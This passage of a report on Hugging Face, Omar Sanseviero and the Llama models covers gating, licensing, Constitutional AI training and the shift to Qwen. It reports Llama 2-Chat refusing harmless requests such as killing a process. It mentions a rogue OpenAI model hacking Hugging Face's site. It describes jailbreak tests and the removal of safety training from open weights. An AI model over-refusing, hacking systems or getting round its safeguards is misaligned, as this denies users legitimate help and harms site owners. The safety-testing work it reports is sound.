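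Llama 2's model card tells readers to accept the licence on Meta's website "before requesting access here". Code Llama's card has much of the same wording but leaves that instruction out, which suggests that Code Llama wasn't gated at launch. However, Sanseviero and others edited the card after the launch, so someone may have removed the instruction. Code Llama's repository had no gate in August 2026.

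The card now describes the repository as "non-official" and refers readers to Meta's own version, which Meta gates. This probably explains why *CodeLlama*, a 2026 assessment by the European Open Source AI Index, lists the model as gated. The assessment covers the 70B Instruct model in Meta's organisation, released months after the original launch. The same family of models is therefore available on one website with and without a gate, and the licence applies either way.

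### What a gate can and cannot do

The gate gave Meta a record of who had agreed to its terms. A publisher can download a list of each person's username, full name, email address and request time, which could be useful in a dispute over the licence. The publisher can also refuse people or block visitors with EU internet addresses. But these checks are only as reliable as the information users provide, and an ordinary Hugging Face gate requires little more than an account and an email address.

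A gate also controls access only to its own repository. On the *Latent Space* podcast, Willison said he had downloaded a copy of Llama 2 to his laptop that afternoon, and that a converted version was circulating on Hugging Face. He expected every version to be available without a waiting list within 48 hours, and called Meta's form "kind of stupid". The first Llama had spread through a leak, but this time Meta's licence allowed people to share the files as long as they included the agreement. The licence didn't require them to gate their copies, though some did.

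Meta's refusals therefore had a limited effect, because people could get copies of the model elsewhere without giving Meta a name. When a user named Ricardo asked how to appeal after Meta denied him access to Llama 2, another user recommended ungated copies from Unsloth, saying the content was "basically the same".

Meta has even less control after the download. Meta says in its FAQ that it cannot see what people enter into a downloaded model or what the model produces, unless they publish it or send it to the company. This protects privacy, which is one reason hospitals and governments might prefer a model they can run themselves. It also means Meta would usually learn of a breach only if somebody reported it. The acceptable use policy includes an email address for such reports. People with the weights can also undo a model's safety training. Meta could end their licence, but it could not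 check that they had deleted the files.

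## What did he and Hugging Face say Llama meant for open AI, and has it held up?

Hugging Face presented Llama 2 as an open substitute for the closed chatbots of 2023. Sanseviero made that claim with three co-authors, but on his own he said little about Llama itself. He talked mostly about the software and people around a model, and what he said about them has held up better than the hopes for Llama.

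### What the launch posts promised

Hugging Face called Llama 2 and Code Llama "open-access" and described their licence as permissive. In the Llama 2 post, it told readers waiting for an open alternative to closed chatbots to choose Llama 2-Chat.

"Open-access" was more careful than Meta's "open source", because it means only that people can get the model. The authors didn't explain the choice, and the company wasn't strict about it. Its Code Llama post describes the VS Code extension as a way to test "open source code completion models", then says the extension now works with Code Llama. "Permissive" was also generous. Programmers normally use the word for licences with few conditions, like Apache 2.0, whereas Meta's had a user limit and a long list of banned uses.

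Llama 2-Chat was a closer substitute for some closed chatbots than for others. On the *Latent Space* podcast, Matt Bornstein of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it answered some questions as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The hosts wrote in their notes that it was nowhere near GPT-4 or Claude 2. They thought it would matter most to organisations that have to keep their data in-house.

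Llama 2 was also less open than its predecessor in one respect. Willison pointed out on the podcast that Meta had described the first Llama's training data in enough detail for others to more or less replicate it, but Meta published no such breakdown for Llama 2. He wondered whether the reason was the comedian Sarah Silverman's lawsuit against Meta over training data that included about 190,000 pirated e-books. Hugging Face's Nathan Lambert said a colleague who worked on ethics had immediately noticed the phrase "publicly available data", which can still include copyrighted work. He was also skeptical of Meta's use of words like "democratize". The Llama 2 launch post includes none of these reservations.

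### Does open release make a model safer?

Meta argued that releasing the weights lets outsiders find and fix a model's faults. Hugging Face did not make this argument in its launch posts. Its Llama 2 post mentions safety only when reporting that Llama 2-Chat scored well on it.

Outsiders found faults almost immediately. Alessio Fanelli, one of the podcast's hosts, described a user who asked how to kill a process, that is, stop a running program, and got a refusal because killing is wrong. Willison asked for a list of animal emoji and was told the request was disrespectful. These faults were mild and came from excessive caution. Meta had to look for the dangerous ones itself before the release, and according to Fanelli it held back a 34-billion-weight version of Llama 2 because it lacked the time to test it for harmful behavior.

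Faults are harder to fix than to find, because Meta cannot correct the copies people already have. Fortune (2025) raised the same concern about Google's Gemma 3. People can still repair their own copies, and Sanseviero helped write a guide to doing so.

### Constitutional AI with open models

Hugging Face's guide *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) applies a training method from the AI company Anthropic to an open-weight model. Sanseviero is the fifth of seven authors, and the guide doesn't list each author's contribution.

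Mistral 7B Instruct, a helpful model with few safeguards, was given requests, such as how to steal an iPhone, from an Anthropic dataset designed to provoke bad answers. The model answered, criticised its own answer using one of a list of written principles (the "constitution"), and rewrote it. This produced about 42,600 examples without anyone writing or rating answers by hand.

The authors used half of the examples to train the base version of Mistral 7B to imitate the rewritten answers. The other half became pairs, from which the model learned to prefer the rewritten answer to the original. They also mixed in ordinary helpful conversations, so that the model would not become safe but useless. They then tried ten harmful requests that were not in the training data, with and without an instruction to behave safely and a "jailbreak", a prompt telling the model to ignore its rules. The table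 shows how many of the ten requests each model handled without a harmful answer:

| Model | Request alone | Safety instruction | Jailbreak | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without constitutional training | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| With constitutional training | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |

The method clearly helped, but the test used only ten requests, and the authors called the evaluation "vibes based". The jailbreak still worked half the time. Training on the new data did not make the model less helpful. Its score on a standard chat test rose slightly, from about 6.25 to 6.38, when the authors added 15% of the safety data. They suspected that the score rose partly because a stronger model had written the answers.

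This is an example of outsiders making an open-weight model safer, as Meta had said they would. But the authors also showed how easily a user can change the principles, by making a second model that refused harmful requests sarcastically, in imitation of xAI's Grok. Users who want fewer safeguards can change the principles too.

In July 2026, after a rogue OpenAI model had hacked its site, Hugging Face said it had defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), a Reuters story, lists this among the incidents behind growing interest in open weights. The incident is a good argument for defenders having such models, although attackers also benefit from the lack of restrictions.

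### What Sanseviero said himself

In the DX.Tips interview, Sanseviero called Hugging Face "the Switzerland" of the machine-learning community, meaning that it works with everyone and tries to "grow the pie" instead of competing for a share of it. He said it helped maintain libraries that other groups had started, including bitsandbytes, which the Llama 2 fine-tuning recipe used for 4-bit loading. It also gave developers free computing and cash grants without conditions. He thought people underestimated this side of the company because they mostly saw the models and libraries.

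Neutrality was also good business for Hugging Face, and it gave the company little reason to criticise a partner's licence. Sanseviero didn't discuss that tension in the interview.

His other main theme was access for people outside the field. He said more and more programmers with no machine-learning background wanted to use these models, but the field's complexity and speed overwhelmed them. He wanted tools that any developer could use, and more people who understood both machine learning and a subject such as chemistry or health. One of his most rewarding moments had been a project to translate Alpaca, the Stanford work built on the first Llama, into Spanish. The project came after two years of building connections with Spanish-speaking developers.

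Sanseviero also writes on his personal website that he tries to do most of his work in the open. Neither the site's front page nor the interview includes a statement from him on catastrophic risk, regulation, or models that might be too dangerous to release, but neither is about those subjects, so the omission is not evidence of what he thinks about them.

### What happened to Llama?

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Critics widely panned it, according to Fortune (2026). Meta then spent billions of dollars on a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. Meta kept the weights private, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes as a pivot from its open-source strategy. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that open models would follow, according to Ars Technica's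 *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

In August Meta released an open model again, under a different name from Llama. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights and runs on a home computer with one graphics card. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, so Meta had finally used a standard open-source licence for a language model of this kind. The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggested that Meta might also be trying to regain momentum after falling behind its rivals.

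In the essay, Zuckerberg changed position on training with other models' output. He wanted to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Meta's Llama 2 licence had banned such training.

In October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) repeats the old argument that open releases help safety work advance across the field. This time Meta added that open weights have "considerations" of their own, and said it had therefore given the model extra safety training. Meta also went back to writing its own licence, with "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. It called the model "open-weight"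 throughout the announcement, which is closer to Hugging Face's wording in 2023 than to Meta's.

### Who leads now?

The word "US" in Meta's title matters because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In August 2026, BNN Bloomberg named Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as rivals to the top American systems. By that standard, the promise of an open alternative to closed chatbots has held up well, though models other than Llama fulfilled it.

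Llama lost its lead in downloads during 2025. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen family passed it in September, at about 325 million total downloads, and reached 942 million by March 2026. Fortune (2026) cited Hugging Face figures for 2026 that put Google at 418 million downloads and Meta at 227 million. Alibaba said its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, which is consistent with the ATOM count only if the two figures include very different sets of models.

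Developers also build on Qwen more often. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* counts over 113,000 models derived from Qwen in mid-2025, against 27,000 for Llama. A Hugging Face report from August 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 for Qwen, 4.7 times the number for Llama. That puts Llama at about 32,000, so people were still adding new versions, but slowly. The two reports probably count differently, because at the later report's daily growth rate, Qwen would have started 2026 with no more derivatives than the earlier report gives for mid-2025.

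People still use Llama. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that developers had downloaded Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both from 2024, more than 500 million times in 2025. *The ATOM Report* finds that about 10% of new derived models are still based on Llama, even though Meta has released few models. Downloads are also a poor measure of which large models matter, because models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads where the model's size is known, according to theCUBE Research.

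Researchers' choices show a similar shift. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at which models appear in papers on language models. Among papers that used a single model family, Qwen accounted for about half of open-weight choices, and Chinese models, including Qwen, for 60.5%.

### Was it a mistake to rely on Meta?

Developers who built on Llama depended on one company's decisions. Brand and Lambert (2025) recall in *2025 Open Models Year in Review* that in 2024 people working with open models mostly relied on Llama 3 and were looking ahead to the next generation. When Llama 4 disappointed and Meta's next model was closed, they had no better Llama to move to. Meta's licence made this worse for some of them, since later versions excluded Europeans from the multimodal models. Developers could still use the old models, and a standard open-source licence would have given them better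 terms, but it would not have solved the main problem, because no licence obliges a company to pay for training the next model.

But much of the work done for Llama can also be used with other models. Transformers can load a Qwen model as easily as a Llama model, and QLoRA works on both. Sanseviero and his co-authors used Mistral for their Constitutional AI article only six months after the Llama 2 launch. The clearest example is llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. It is named after Llama, but people now use it for Google's Gemma, and Meta lists it among the programs that run Muse Spark Open.

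This reply is mostly right. Switching takes work, because a developer has to repeat any fine-tuning on the new model, but the speed of the move to Qwen suggests that the work was manageable. The tools could not remove the need for some company to train large models and give them away. Alibaba now has much of the position that Meta had in 2024, and its users face much the same risk.

### Gemma and Google DeepMind

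Sanseviero now leads developer experience at Google DeepMind. According to his RAISE Summit biography, he is responsible for the Gemini API and works on launching the closed models Gemini and Veo, a video model, as well as the open Gemma models. He is no longer a neutral party, since he works for one of the companies whose models Hugging Face hosts.

He still makes several of the same arguments. In a talk a week after the release of Gemma 4, written up in AI Engineer's *Gemma, DeepMind's Family of Open Models* (2026), he argued that developers should be able to keep their existing tools, so someone who fine-tunes models with Hugging Face's Transformers should not have to switch to Keras, a library that began at Google. His team therefore worked with Hugging Face and the makers of other popular tools before the launch, much as Meta had done with Llama 2.

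Wider access is still a theme. He showed a phone writing code in airplane mode and a laptop running ten copies of Gemma at once, and he encouraged developers to train the model further on languages with little digital text, such as Quechua in Peru, where he lived for nine years. In the talk he reported more than 100,000 models derived from Gemma. The Hugging Face report from that August gives a lower figure for Google, 82,506.

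Gemma has moved further towards open licensing than Llama did. Developers had asked for a conventional open-source licence instead of Google's own terms, and Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reports that the Gemma family had passed a billion downloads by 20 August 2026.

His pitch for open models is narrower than the one in the Llama 2 post. He recommended Gemma for work that has to stay on private servers, such as finance or legal review, and for places without an internet connection, such as planes and the subway. He told anyone in the audience who wanted the most capable model to use Gemini or another model through an API.
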